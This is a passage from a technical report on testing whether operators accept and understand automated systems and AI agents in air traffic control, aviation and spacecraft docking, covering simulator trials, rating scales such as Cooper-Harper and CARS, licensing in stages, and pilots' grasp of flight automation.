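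The company also has to label each measure as pass/fail or diagnostic. A pass/fail measure might be whether the crew restores cooling within the time that the safety analysis allows. A diagnostic measure, such as a workload rating, helps to explain why a crew was late. Each measure needs a criterion with a stated basis, which can be an engineering requirement, the performance of earlier systems, or expert judgement. Before the design is accepted, the company must resolve every problem that a pass/fail measure exposes. The NRC, unlike the US Army's headset programme, requires any test plan submitted in advance to contain the detailed scenarios and criteria, and does not accept a promise to write them later.

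These tests assess performance, though. Operators' own reports are among the permitted measures, but a crew could pass every scenario and still dislike the control room. An organisation that wants evidence of acceptance can use the same sampling method and then ask the crews whether they accept the system.

The NRC also wants the company to record how the tests differ from real operations. One difference it cites is that a simulator has no conflict between productivity and safety. A crew may readily shut down a simulated reactor because nobody loses any electricity. Similarly, operators may accept a cautious automated system in a trial but resent it when the delays are real.

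### Staged faults, replayed incidents and longer trials

Staging a fault is the surest way to expose operators to a rare error. All twelve operators in the earlier example could see it in one afternoon. But an operator who sees five failures in an afternoon, from a system that normally fails once in 500 hours, will be unusually alert and may judge the system too harshly. The NRC warns that people in a test may also try to guess what the testers want, or try harder because someone is watching. Testers can reduce these effects by including many uneventful runs and keeping the timing of faults secret, but they can stage only the failures that someone has thought of.

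Replaying a real incident preserves its timing and confusion, including details that a scriptwriter would leave out. The main drawback is that a recording can't respond to what operators do. If an operator turns an aircraft that kept its course in the real incident, a simulator has to generate what happens next. Operators may also recognise a well-known incident and know what is coming. And if the incident involved an older version of the system, the current version may not make the same error.

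A longer trial keeps errors as rare as they are in practice and gives operators time to become bored and tired. It is the most realistic remedy but also the slowest, and it is too slow to use alone for an error that occurs once in 500 hours.

A reasonable plan would stage faults so that every operator sees the serious errors, then tell the operators how often those errors are likely to happen in practice. Otherwise they would have to guess the rate from a trial in which the testers had deliberately distorted it. A smaller group could work much longer sessions to reveal problems that don't appear in short ones.

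### Three hours of automated separation

*Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, Homola and colleagues, 2011) describes simulations that NASA ran in early 2010. In the simulated future system, software detects conflicts between aircraft and usually sends new routes to the pilots by itself. Controllers supervise the software, steer traffic around storms and handle whatever it passes to them. Fifteen active and recently retired controllers and supervisors took part on four afternoons. Each run lasted three hours, with one-hour shifts, breaks and handovers.

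The researchers combined light or heavy scheduled arrivals with growing or fading storms to make four scenarios, one for each afternoon. Simulated traffic averaged about twice the normal density. One sector, usually limited to 18 aircraft, reached 62.

The scripts contained 1,450 cases in which aircraft would have come too close if nobody had acted. The controllers and software prevented all but 42. Ten of those losses of separation happened in the first hour, twelve in the second and twenty in the third. Average acceptance on a ten-point scale fell significantly, in the statistical sense, from 7.15 for the first hour to 6.56 for the third. A one-hour test would have produced the higher rating and included fewer than a quarter of the losses of separation.

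The design can't fully separate the effect of fatigue from that of a harder task, because traffic was lighter in the first hour than later. Each combination also ran only once, so its effect is mixed with that of practice. Prevot and colleagues call the study exploratory, and its figures are more useful for showing what long runs can reveal than for measuring the effect of each condition.

Some of the effects could hardly have appeared in separate half-hour tests. Controllers reported higher workload when storms arrived, and it stayed high after the storms had gone. A test that treated the next clear period as a fresh condition would have missed this carry-over. Workload seemed to depend on weather and scheduled arrivals, because they gave controllers something to do, rather than on the number of aircraft. When both were light, controllers called the work "dull and boring". A test that varied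 only the amount of traffic would have missed most of what made the job hard.

These controllers encountered far more failures than the twelve operators in the earlier calculation. The 42 losses of separation happened over 96 controller-hours, or about 3.5 per controller over eight hours. But 62% of them occurred in parts of two of the eight sectors, on routes into and out of two airports. Since each team rotated between neighbouring sectors, some controllers probably saw many failures and others very few. Anyone interpreting acceptance ratings from such a trial should check which errors each person saw.

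### A trainee controller's exam for AI agents

Designing conditions from scratch leaves a lot of room for bias, so some researchers have used existing ones. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, put two AI agents through part of the basic course for British air traffic controllers. The course follows legal requirements that the Civil Aviation Authority enforces. The work was a joint project of the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK.

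Human trainees spend five months on the course and control about thirty practice exercises in a fictional airspace called Medway. The researchers rebuilt these exercises in a simulator and let the agents practise on them. They held back three more half-hour exercises for the exam. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report, grading each skill on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then read the reports together and rated each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate had to be satisfactory in every skill to pass, and there was no numerical pass mark.

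The agent Hawk followed rules that its developers had drawn from interviews with experts, while the agent Falcon used an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient routes.

The table gives the assessor's ratings, with a pass for each skill rated satisfactory.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
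| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both agents therefore failed. The safety result shows the value of expert judges. The assessor recorded no loss of separation by either agent, so a computer that only counted such losses would have given both a perfect score. But trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. For example, they might tell a climbing aircraft to level off safely below another instead of relying on a later turn. The assessor noted six times when Hawk had not ensured separation in this way, plus one unsafe instruction.

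The researchers also tested the instructors' consistency and the simulator's accuracy. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, far above chance but short of the 1 that would mean perfect agreement. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. The researchers also replayed trainees' instructions in the simulator and compared the flight paths with those from the college's own equipment. Depending on the exercise, between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed close enough to the college's paths that instructors thought the differences unlikely to create or remove a conflict.

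The exam covered less than the human version. The researchers left out radio communication and what the college calls human factors, such as resilience after a mistake. They fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance and could switch off the wind if an agent couldn't handle it. The judges were instructors who assessed the agents from outside, not controllers who had to share a shift with an agent. On the trust scale, the instructors were closer to testers than to operators, so a pass would not have shown that operators accepted the agents.

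Three half-hour exercises are also unlikely to catch a rare error. If an agent made a serious mistake once in 500 hours, the chance of seeing it in the exam would be about 0.3%. Hawk's improvement also calls for some caution, because the developers revised Hawk after reading the assessor's comments. If the retest used the same three exercises, they were no longer truly hidden.

### Licensing a system in steps

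An agent that is examined like a trainee could also be licensed like one. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) proposed this for US military systems in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*. A driver's licence lets someone drive certain vehicles for certain purposes, and it requires enough evidence, but not proof that the driver will never crash. An autonomous system could similarly be licensed for particular missions in particular conditions. Its developers would support each claim about the system, such as that it won't hit obstacles, with evidence and an argument linking the evidence to the claim.

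Their example is a drone that plans its own flight path. Wind pushes it off course and makes its speed estimates less accurate, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. The drone might first get a licence for light wind over flat ground, then separate licences for stronger wind and for obstacles, and only later one for both together. In effect, the authority would release the drone for one combination of conditions at a time. Operators' acceptance should follow the same steps, because an operator who has accepted the drone in strong wind and, separately, among trees has not yet accepted it in both conditions together.

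Step-by-step licences also suit the public. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. That could well be true, but a familiar exam could also reassure people more than it should, raising their trust in a system without making it more trustworthy.

Licensing people also depends on more than an exam. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, describes qualifying military pilots as largely a matter of trust. A commanding officer who qualifies a pilot trusts that pilot's decisions in off-nominal conditions, most of which no test has covered. The officer can do this partly because people who have mastered the syllabus tend to handle unfamiliar situations in roughly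 predictable ways.

An exam that shows a person understands a concept probably does not show the same for a machine. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize the problem in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. F_h is the set of ways people might interpret a concept, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a good exam for people if f* is the only interpretation in F_h that gives the correct answer to every question. Such an exam can be short because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, which examiners know. A machine's interpretation may lie outside F_h, so it can agree with f* on every question in S and be wrong elsewhere.

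In one study, seven language models correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94% of the time. But when they had given a correct definition, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example or edit one. A person who can define a rhyme scheme can normally write a verse that follows it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so those rates are out of date, and explaining a concept is very different from directing aircraft. But whatever the current rates are, an exam designed to catch human misunderstandings may miss a machine's.

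A related weakness of graduated licensing is that novice drivers improve with practice during the restricted stage, whereas a system with fixed software does not. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan raised similar doubts about self-driving vehicles, according to Cars.com's *Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?* The stages can still be worthwhile because each one produces evidence about the system. Tate and colleagues want data from early use to support wider licences, but they admit that there is no settled method for determining how much confidence such evidence justifies. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues also warn that testing poorly covers a complex system's possible situations.

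A partial remedy is to vary the exercises used to test human controllers in ways that examiners would hardly bother to try on a person. Examiners could rename the aircraft, add a little wind or move one aircraft by a mile, then repeat the run hundreds of times. These changes would barely affect a competent controller's plan. If an agent passes an exercise but fails when one aircraft starts a mile further north, its licence should cover little more than that exercise.

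## Measuring acceptance with ratings

After operators have used a system in suitable conditions, the organisation needs their judgements in a form it can compare with its pass mark, so most programmes ask for a numerical rating. The best-developed method comes from test flying, where pilots have used the same ten-point scale since 1969. NASA later adapted the scale for the controllers who tried pFAST.

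### A decision tree for test pilots

The Cooper-Harper scale comes from *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969). Engineers could already measure how precisely a pilot flew, but those measurements often failed to separate good aircraft from bad ones, because skilled pilots adapt. In an aircraft that handles badly, the pilot works harder to land in the same place and has less attention left for everything else. The landing data don't show the extra effort, but the pilot notices it, so Cooper and Harper asked pilots to judge performance and effort together.

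Each rating applies to a defined task with stated standards. *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications* (Bailey, Jackson and colleagues, 2009) describes a landing test in which the pilot approaches to one side of the runway and must sidestep onto the centreline shortly before touchdown. Desired performance means landing 1,000 to 1,500 feet past the start of the runway, within 10 feet of the centreline, and descending at less than 4 feet per second. Adequate performance means landing 750 to 2,250 feet past the start, within 27 feet of the centreline, and descending at less than 7 feet per second.

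The pilot then answers up to three questions. Is the aircraft controllable? Is adequate performance attainable with a tolerable workload? Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? The first "no" determines the category, and short descriptions help the pilot choose a number within it.

| Pilot's answers | Rating | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Not controllable | 10 | Improvement is mandatory |
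| Controllable, but adequate performance takes more than a tolerable workload | 7 to 9 | Deficiencies require improvement |
| Adequate performance at a tolerable workload, but not satisfactory | 4 to 6 | Deficiencies warrant improvement |
| Satisfactory | 1 to 3 | Good enough as it is |

A pilot who meets the desired standard with minimal extra effort, but notices some mildly unpleasant traits, gives a 3. A pilot who needs extensive effort to meet even the adequate standard gives a 6.

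Earlier versions of the scale used the word "acceptable" for ratings from 1 to 6. Cooper and Harper explain that it meant the pilot would agree to use the aircraft for its role and put up with its faults, which is close to what acceptance means in this report. A pilot could therefore accept an aircraft and still want it changed. The final version replaced "acceptable" with "tolerable" because people kept confusing the pilot's judgement with official standards.

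A pilot's standard for accepting an aircraft can differ from his airline's. One airline pilot rated some aircraft 5 and 6 for the landing approach, which meant that he would use them, but later said that his airline would not accept anything worse than 4½. Cooper and Harper concluded that this remark reflected the views of airline management. An airline may reasonably demand more than the minimum its pilots can tolerate, so the ratings and the remark are consistent. Anyone who takes a pass mark from such a scale should therefore know whose standard it represents.

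The scale is still current. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) printed an adapted copy in its last issue of that year.

### How ratings became pass levels

Cooper and Harper's scale ranks aircraft, but they did not claim that its steps were equal. The difference between a 3 and a 4 may be larger or smaller than the difference between a 6 and a 7. Engineers did arithmetic on the ratings anyway, as Cooper and Harper had worried they would.

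Two American military standards now convert the ratings into three levels, where Level 1 means satisfactory, Level 2 acceptable and Level 3 only controllable. According to Bailey and colleagues, the handbook for fixed-wing aircraft recommends three to six pilots for each test condition and uses the median of their ratings, which must be no worse than 3.5 for Level 1, 6.5 for Level 2 and 9.5 for Level 3. The pilots' comments must also support the result. The Army's helicopter standard requires at least three pilots and uses the mean, with limits of 3.5, 6.5 and 8.5. Both standards require Level 1 in normal operation and allow lower levels after failures if those failures are rare enough.

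Using the median instead of the mean can change whether a system passes. Suppose five pilots give ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 7. The median is 3, which passes Level 1, but the mean is 3.8, which fails. If they instead give 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4, the median of 4 fails and the mean of 3.2 passes.

The median suits the scale better because it depends only on the order of the ratings, but it doesn't reflect how bad the worst rating is. If the pilot who gave a 7 had expected to lose control and given a 10, the median would still be 3. Neither calculation lets a single pilot block acceptance, so evaluators have to use the comments to catch a serious problem that only one pilot noticed. In F-35 fighter tests, the military looks at the comments behind an outlying rating to find out whether the cause was the aircraft, the task's workload or something peculiar to that evaluation.

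Sometimes pilots split into two groups, and there is no outlier. Bailey and colleagues describe aircraft configurations that pilots rated either 4 or 7. Both groups could achieve the desired performance, but one thought the deficiencies warranted improvement and the other found them so objectionable that improvement was required. With three pilots in each group, the mean and the median would both be 5.5. That rating would describe an aircraft in which pilots must work hard for merely adequate performance, which none of them reported.

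These pass levels also rest on the opinions of trained test pilots. The fixed-wing handbook requires raters to have that training and experience of the class of aircraft, which makes them testers, not operators, in this report's terms. Bailey and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which a few pilots, given longer evaluations, produced the same typical ratings as a larger group given shorter ones, and gave better comments. Using few pilots therefore makes sense when the aim is to improve an aircraft, but a handful of raters is unlikely to include the one operator in forty who will refuse to use it.

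### The version for air traffic controllers

The Controller Acceptance Rating Scale (CARS) was a tool for release decisions from the start. *Development and Validation of the Controller Acceptance Rating Scale (CARS)* (Lee, Kerns and Bone, 2001) reports that NASA wanted a number it could track over time to help decide when pFAST was ready to move from the simulator to a trial with live traffic, and later to daily use.

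For CARS, NASA kept the ten points but reversed them, so that 1 is unacceptable and 10 is completely acceptable. Cooper and Harper had considered a reversal in 1969 but decided against it because so many people already used 3½ and 6½ as boundaries. NASA also replaced the aircraft-handling terms with software terms. The questions in CARS cover controllability, tolerability, satisfaction and desirability, and Lee and colleagues treat desirability as acceptability.

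A CARS rating of 8 means that the tool has mildly unpleasant deficiencies that need minimum compensation. Compensation is the extra effort a controller makes to make up for the tool's faults. A rating of 3 on the pilots' scale has almost the same description. If the rest of the scale is reversed just as exactly, a CARS rating is 11 minus the pilots' rating, and the pilots' boundaries of 3.5 and 6.5 become 7.5 and 4.5 on CARS.

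The boundary between acceptance and dissent is then unclear. A CARS rating of 6 would correspond to a pilot's rating of 5, and Cooper and Harper counted an aircraft rated 5 as good enough to use. But Lee and colleagues plot their results on a chart that runs only from 6 to 10, and label its lower part "needs improvement" and its upper part "acceptable". A programme that adopts CARS should therefore decide beforehand whether a 6 counts as dissent.

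### What the validation found

Lee and colleagues checked the scale against data from two studies done to support decisions about the tools, not to validate the scale. They had no objective standard or better measure of acceptability to compare it with, so they could only check whether the ratings behaved as a measure of acceptance should.

In the pFAST trial, controllers generally gave higher ratings when they agreed with the runway advice and lower ones when they thought the suggested landing order was often wrong. The researchers also used a version of NASA's Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire about demands, effort and frustration. Workload explained about 36% of the variance in the acceptance ratings, which were most strongly linked to frustration and overall effort.

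The pFAST ratings had a mean of 7.8 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so at most about six of the 166 ratings could have been 2 or lower, and there was no large block of outright rejections. But if the ratings followed a bell curve, about two in five were 7 or lower, which on the pilots' scale would mean deficiencies that warrant improvement.

The second study examined the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), which warns controllers of future conflicts between aircraft and lets them check whether a changed flight plan would cause new ones. Twelve controllers worked in six teams at the training facility of Indianapolis Center. Each team had a radar controller and an associate, who was the tool's main user. Every team worked under six conditions, with URET on or off in three kinds of traffic: structured, unstructured, and unstructured at high volume.

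With URET on, the mean rating was 8.33, with a standard deviation of 1.08. In structured traffic, the tool made almost no difference to the associates' ratings. In the two unstructured conditions, their ratings fell without the tool and were significantly higher with it. The radar controllers' ratings showed no such effect. The workload questionnaire showed no overall effect of URET for either group, which suggests that CARS can detect changes that a workload measure misses.

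But controllers also gave ratings when the tool, URET, was off, so they must have been judging the whole working arrangement, including the traffic. A high rating in an easy condition may therefore be weak evidence about the tool, and a programme needs a comparison without the tool to measure how much it contributed.

Workload explained only about 20% of the variance this time. Lee and colleagues presume that the rest reflects other influences on acceptance, and some of it probably does. Job satisfaction and the amount of training required are plausible influences. Some of the rest must also be chance. One link with workload ran in an unexpected direction, with higher ratings when the pace was faster. Traffic was light to moderate, so the controllers may have had too little to do, like those who found NASA's automated separation dull.

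Lee and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because the samples were small. They also wanted to see how CARS ratings change when a tool is unreliable, which is essential to know before using CARS as a release criterion. Controllers may also gradually change how they use the scale. The pFAST trial lasted about six months, and the researchers thought a refresher course halfway through would have helped.

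### What one low score means

In the URET experiment, Lee and colleagues calculated how consistently different controllers rated the same conditions. The coefficient was .78 for radar controllers and .81 for associates, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Those figures are fairly high, but they apply to a group's average rating. A single controller's rating is less reliable because its errors aren't averaged out.

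The Spearman-Brown formula converts one figure into the other. If r is the reliability of the average of k ratings, the reliability of a single rating is

r₁ = r / (k − (k − 1)r).

Six teams means six raters of each kind, so the reliability of a single rating is .78 / (6 − 5 × .78) = .37 for radar controllers and .81 / (6 − 5 × .81) = .42 for associates. Only about 40% of the variation in single ratings therefore reflects differences between conditions that the controllers agree on.

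Suppose the average rating across all conditions is 8, and one controller gives a particular condition a 4. The best estimate of the average rating a large group would give that condition is 0.4 of the way from 8 to 4, or 8 − 0.4 × (8 − 4) = 6.4. The low rating is a reason to look more closely at the condition, but it greatly exaggerates how bad the group would find it.

The remaining 60% includes both lasting disagreement and passing influences, such as a bad night's sleep. The published coefficients can't separate the two, so they don't show whether the controller is a dissenter. A controller who gives a score of 4 might firmly hold that judgement and repeat it every day for a year, or might give a 7 the next morning.

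Chance alone can produce apparent dissenters in a large enough group. Suppose all forty docking controllers would rate the network 8 on average, but each rating varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.8, which is roughly what the URET figures imply if all the disagreement was noise. Each controller then has about a 3% chance of giving a score of 6 or lower, and there is about a 71% chance that at least one of the forty will. A programme that counted every such score as dissent would therefore usually report dissent by mistake.

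If every controller gives a second rating on another day, and only two low scores count as dissent, the chance of a false dissenter falls to about 4%. Everyone should rate twice, because low scorers might raise their scores to avoid more questions if only they were asked again. Test pilots already do something similar. Bailey and colleagues recommend repeating 10% to 20% of evaluations without telling the pilot which aircraft configuration is being repeated.

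By the same formula, an average rating needs 13 to 16 controllers to reach a reliability of .9. Such an average gives a much better estimate of how the group sees the system, but a criterion of universal acceptance depends on individual views, which an average doesn't show.

### When the system does the work

So far, controllers have mostly rated decision aids. Carvell and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no operational system automated controllers' decisions. Existing tools predicted flight paths and flagged possible conflicts.

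Compensation is central to both rating scales. Pilots and controllers notice a poor tool partly through the extra effort it demands. If a neural network docks a spacecraft by itself, the controller may have nothing to compensate for until something goes wrong, so the network could get an excellent rating just because it demands little effort.

Bailey and colleagues suggest three kinds of evaluation for automated spacecraft. Pilots first fly by hand every task the automation will perform, to understand what it has to do. Next, they take over during an automated task and either finish it or hand control back. Finally, the automation fails and they complete the task themselves. Docking controllers could give a separate rating after each evaluation. A network that earned a 9 for undisturbed approaches and a 3 for takeovers would have a serious problem that a single overall rating might hide.

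### General questionnaires

CARS suits a narrow job and takes some training to use. Many researchers instead choose questionnaires that work for almost any system. Three common ones are the van der Laan acceptance scale, the System Usability Scale (SUS), and the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). The van der Laan scale comes from research on driver assistance, and defence researchers developed TOAST.

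| Questionnaire | What it asks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Laan scale | Nine pairs of opposites, such as useful or useless and irritating or likeable, in two groups: usefulness and satisfaction | Whether the system is fit for a particular task |
| SUS | Ten statements, mostly about ease of use and learning, combined into a score from 0 to 100 | Whether an easy system is any good at its job |
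| TOAST | Nine statements, four about understanding the system and five about its performance | Whether the operator's understanding is correct |

None of them includes a direct question about whether the operator accepts the system for a stated task. The closest is the first statement in SUS, which is about wanting to use the system frequently, but each statement contributes at most 10 points. A controller who found the system very simple but did not want it could strongly disagree with that statement, give the best possible answer to the other nine, and score 90.

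The van der Laan scale is better at separating usefulness from liking, which matters to a designer because an alarm can be both useful and irritating. Averaging the two scores hides this difference, and neither score would show that an operator accepts the alarm by day but not at night. TOAST covers trust more directly than the other two scales because its statements about performance include whether the operator feels comfortable relying on the system's information. Its statements about understanding measure only what operators believe they understand.

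In *Extending air traffic control tasks to control air taxis* (Metz and Schier-Morgenthal, 2024), ten controllers in a simulated tower at Hamburg airport handled air taxis as well as ordinary flights and warned pilots about birds. In the last of three one-hour conditions, an enhanced display showed the air taxi routes and the predicted movements of dangerous wildlife. The display scored 85 on SUS. On an acceptance questionnaire that the researchers call TAS, it scored 78 overall, 87 for usefulness and 93 for satisfaction.

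The overall score is lower than both of its parts, so it can't be their average and must include something else. If a release criterion had required 80 for "acceptance", the display would have failed on the overall score but passed on both parts. A programme should set the pass mark and decide how the score will be calculated before anyone fills in a form.

The scores also look more precise than they are. With ten controllers and a standard deviation of 14, a 95% confidence interval around 78 runs from about 68 to 88. Metz and Schier-Morgenthal report a score of 72 from an earlier study, in which five controllers assessed the display before its revision. The six-point rise is smaller than its standard error of about eight points, so it is weak evidence that the revision increased acceptance. The sample is also open to question because all ten controllers came from other airports, three were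 licensed only for the apron (the area where aircraft park), and two had taken part in the earlier assessment.

It can also be hard to tell what operators are rating. Hunger, Böhm and colleagues (2025), in *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*, tested a plan to have one controller run a sector of airspace that normally needs two, but only under normal conditions. Six support tools took over some of the work. At up to 80% of the sector's maximum declared capacity, the researchers found no harm to safety, workload or efficiency, and estimated that the change could raise cost efficiency by 40%.

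Hunger and colleagues sensibly treat controllers' acceptance as a separate part of feasibility, but their plan both introduces six tools and replaces two controllers with one. A controller could like all six tools and still object to losing the colleague who would catch a mistake. Hunger and colleagues acknowledge that a lone controller has no such check. A single acceptance score would combine this objection with praise for the software. Controllers should rate the tools and the staffing plan separately, because the employer could adopt the tools and keep both controllers.

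### Ratings, intentions and use

An organisation that releases a system needs to know whether operators will use it, but a rating is only indirect evidence of this. Lee and colleagues state that their concept of acceptability assumes a strong correlation with later use, but their two studies did not test that assumption.

The link between acceptance ratings and later use needs testing, as pFAST and URET show. Their mean ratings, 7.8 for pFAST and 8.33 for URET, both round to 8 and so have the same verbal description. In 2001, controllers at Indianapolis and Memphis were using a URET prototype every day, while the FAA stopped work on pFAST, probably because it did not suit other airports.

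Fred Davis's technology acceptance model, from 1989, is a common theory of how opinions lead to use. In this model, people who find a technology useful and easy to use form a favourable attitude, which leads to an intention to use it and then to actual use. Each step can fail, and Legris, Ingham and Collerette concluded in a review that the model and its first major extension explain only about 40% of a system's use. The model also largely leaves out the role of managers, who can make a system compulsory so that people may use it without accepting it.

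When a system doesn't exist yet, people can't base their opinions on using it. Schmitz and Braun (2025), in *Trust your MUM*, interviewed 21 potential operators of a large autonomous underwater vehicle while it was in development. They added trust to Davis's model because the vehicle would work in places where nobody could take over. The interviewees wanted it to explain its decisions, have backups for vital parts and be proven in tests. One said that a mistake once a week would shatter trust. These answers are useful for setting design requirements, but people often tolerate more or less than they predict. Schmitz and Braun note that the sample was small and not representative.

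They also found something more troubling for a release criterion: participants were more willing to hand over control when they kept a sense of personal agency, even if they could not intervene. A designer could therefore raise acceptance by adding a reassuring control that does almost nothing. Before asking for ratings, testers should check that every override available to operators works and tell the operators what each one can't do.

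The docking programme could collect a rating, a stated intention and a record of use from each controller to see where opinion and behaviour differ. The intention might be the answer to "On how many of your next ten approaches would you choose the network?" If a controller gives the network a 9, says they would choose it for eight approaches and uses it for two, someone should find out why. The controller may have been polite in the rating, or may have had a run of bad lighting. If a controller who gave it a 3 uses it often, the shift may just have had too few staff to dock by hand.

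Records of real use come too late for the first release, but a simulator can partly substitute for them. After the twenty approaches in the draft criterion, each controller could do five more, choosing before each one whether to dock by hand or use the network. The choice should carry no penalty, and the supervisor should not see it. If controllers accept the network in their ratings but dock by hand all five times, the programme has reason to question them further before counting them as accepting.

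## Testing whether operators understand the system

A controller can give the docking network a rating of 9, choose it for every approach and still not know what it will do if the target starts to spin. TrRL9 requires understanding as well as acceptance, so ratings and self-reports are not enough.

Hobbs and colleagues' phrase for this, "traceable and logical", could refer to several abilities. An operator might be able to follow the reasons for a decision, predict what the system will do next, or tell where it will fail. Someone can have one without the others. A controller may know from experience that the chaser backs away from a shiny target without knowing why. Another may be able to explain yesterday's approach perfectly but not realise that the network fails when the target is spinning.

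| Ability | Test | Example for the docking network |
|---|---|---|
| Following the reasons | Explain a past decision | Why did the chaser stop 40 metres from the target? |
| Predicting | Predict behaviour in unseen cases | Given this position, lighting and target, what will the chaser do next? |
| Knowing where it fails | Name the conditions for taking over, then recognise them in time | When would you take control of this approach? |

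### Airline pilots and the flight management system

Airline cockpits provide the best evidence that people can work for years with automation they only partly understand. Pilots enter a route, altitudes and speeds into a flight management system, which can then fly the aircraft along that path. The system has many modes and sometimes switches between them without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude.

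Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a survey to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. They had flown the aircraft for an average of 944 hours. About two thirds agreed that its automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

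One crew said their aircraft did not begin its descent at the planned point. Air traffic control had told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, but the crew had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. By the time they worked this out, their airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The system then flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path.

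Sarter and Woods next put 20 airline pilots in a simulator for an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience with such cockpits, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse on questions about unusual situations and about how the system worked.

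| Question | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How would you abort a take-off at 40 knots? | 4 |
| Which two main mode indications will appear during take-off? | 5 |
| When does the go-around mode become available during landing? | 5 |
| What are the three ways to leave the approach mode once it is guiding the final descent? | 3 |
| How does the system hold its speed in each of two types of automatic descent? | 9 for one type, 8 for the other |

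The take-off question was the most serious. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out that step. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen if the pilot skipped it.

The 14 experienced pilots did clearly better than the six trainees on only three tasks. The sample is small, but the result gives little reason to think that hours of use alone produce understanding.

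When they had to make an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 11 of the 14 experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's study chose vertical navigation, the most automated option. Sarter and Woods did not measure acceptance, but these choices show some acceptance in use, because the pilots could choose between modes even though airlines decide which aircraft they fly. Vertical navigation had caused the largest number of problems in the survey, and fewer than half of the 20 pilots could explain how it held its speed.

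In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) ran full simulated flights of the more advanced Airbus A320 and again found mode errors and surprises. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to step in late or not at all, possibly because the system did more by itself.

### Why operators overrate their understanding

After the simulator flight, one pilot told Sarter and Woods, "I never knew that I did not know this." They suggest that such gaps in knowledge go unnoticed because pilots can get by with a few familiar modes, the situations that would expose a gap are rare, and the displays give little feedback about what the automation is doing.

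People also overrate their understanding of much simpler devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, who asked people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. The overestimate was greater for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures. Later researchers have found the effect in experts too.

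One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" when trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker, and wants instructions rather than a lesson on radio waves. Similarly, a controller who agrees that "I understand how the network works" may mean only that they know which buttons to press.

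A simple improvement is to have operators write an explanation of the system before they rate their understanding of it. This should lead them to rate themselves more modestly, but the programme still has to check whether their explanations are right.

### Explaining a past decision

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots short descriptions of incidents in which working automation had done something unexpected, and asked them why it had happened. They accepted an answer if it gave an accurate cause, whether or not it explained how that cause led to the behaviour. An answer that suggested a fix without giving a cause did not count. They analysed questionnaires from 178 pilots.

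When an aircraft overshot the radio beam that marks the line of the runway, 83% of the pilots gave only acceptable explanations. The cause, too sharp a turn, would have been the same in manual flight. When an aircraft missed altitude limits on a programmed descent, 21% did, because a correct explanation depended on calculations that the system doesn't show. Neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's training predicted the scores. Only eight pilots rated their knowledge of automation as small or very small.

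The pilots' opinions still had some value. Pilots who found the flight management system more predictable tended to explain the incidents better. On the programmed descent, pilots who considered the system more complex also tended to give better explanations, which may be because people who think a system is simple haven't looked at it closely.

Mauro and colleagues want pilots to know what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches or misses that target. They don't expect pilots to know the engineering. This is a sensible scope for "traceable". A docking controller could meet that standard without its operators knowing anything about the network's internal calculations.

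Establishing the correct answers for the test is harder. Engineers can usually look up why a flight management system changed mode, but they can't tell from a neural network's code why it produced a given output. They can instead rerun the approach with one thing changed. If the chaser stopped at 40 metres and a controller blames glare, the engineers can remove the glare and keep everything else the same. If the chaser still stops, glare was not necessary for the stop, and the controller's explanation is at best incomplete.

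### Predicting what the system will do

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats the ability to predict an AI's decisions as a minimum for understanding it. The experiment measured this ability separately from whether participants could state the AI's rule and how well they felt they understood it. A prediction test suits the docking network because operators' answers can be scored against what the network does.

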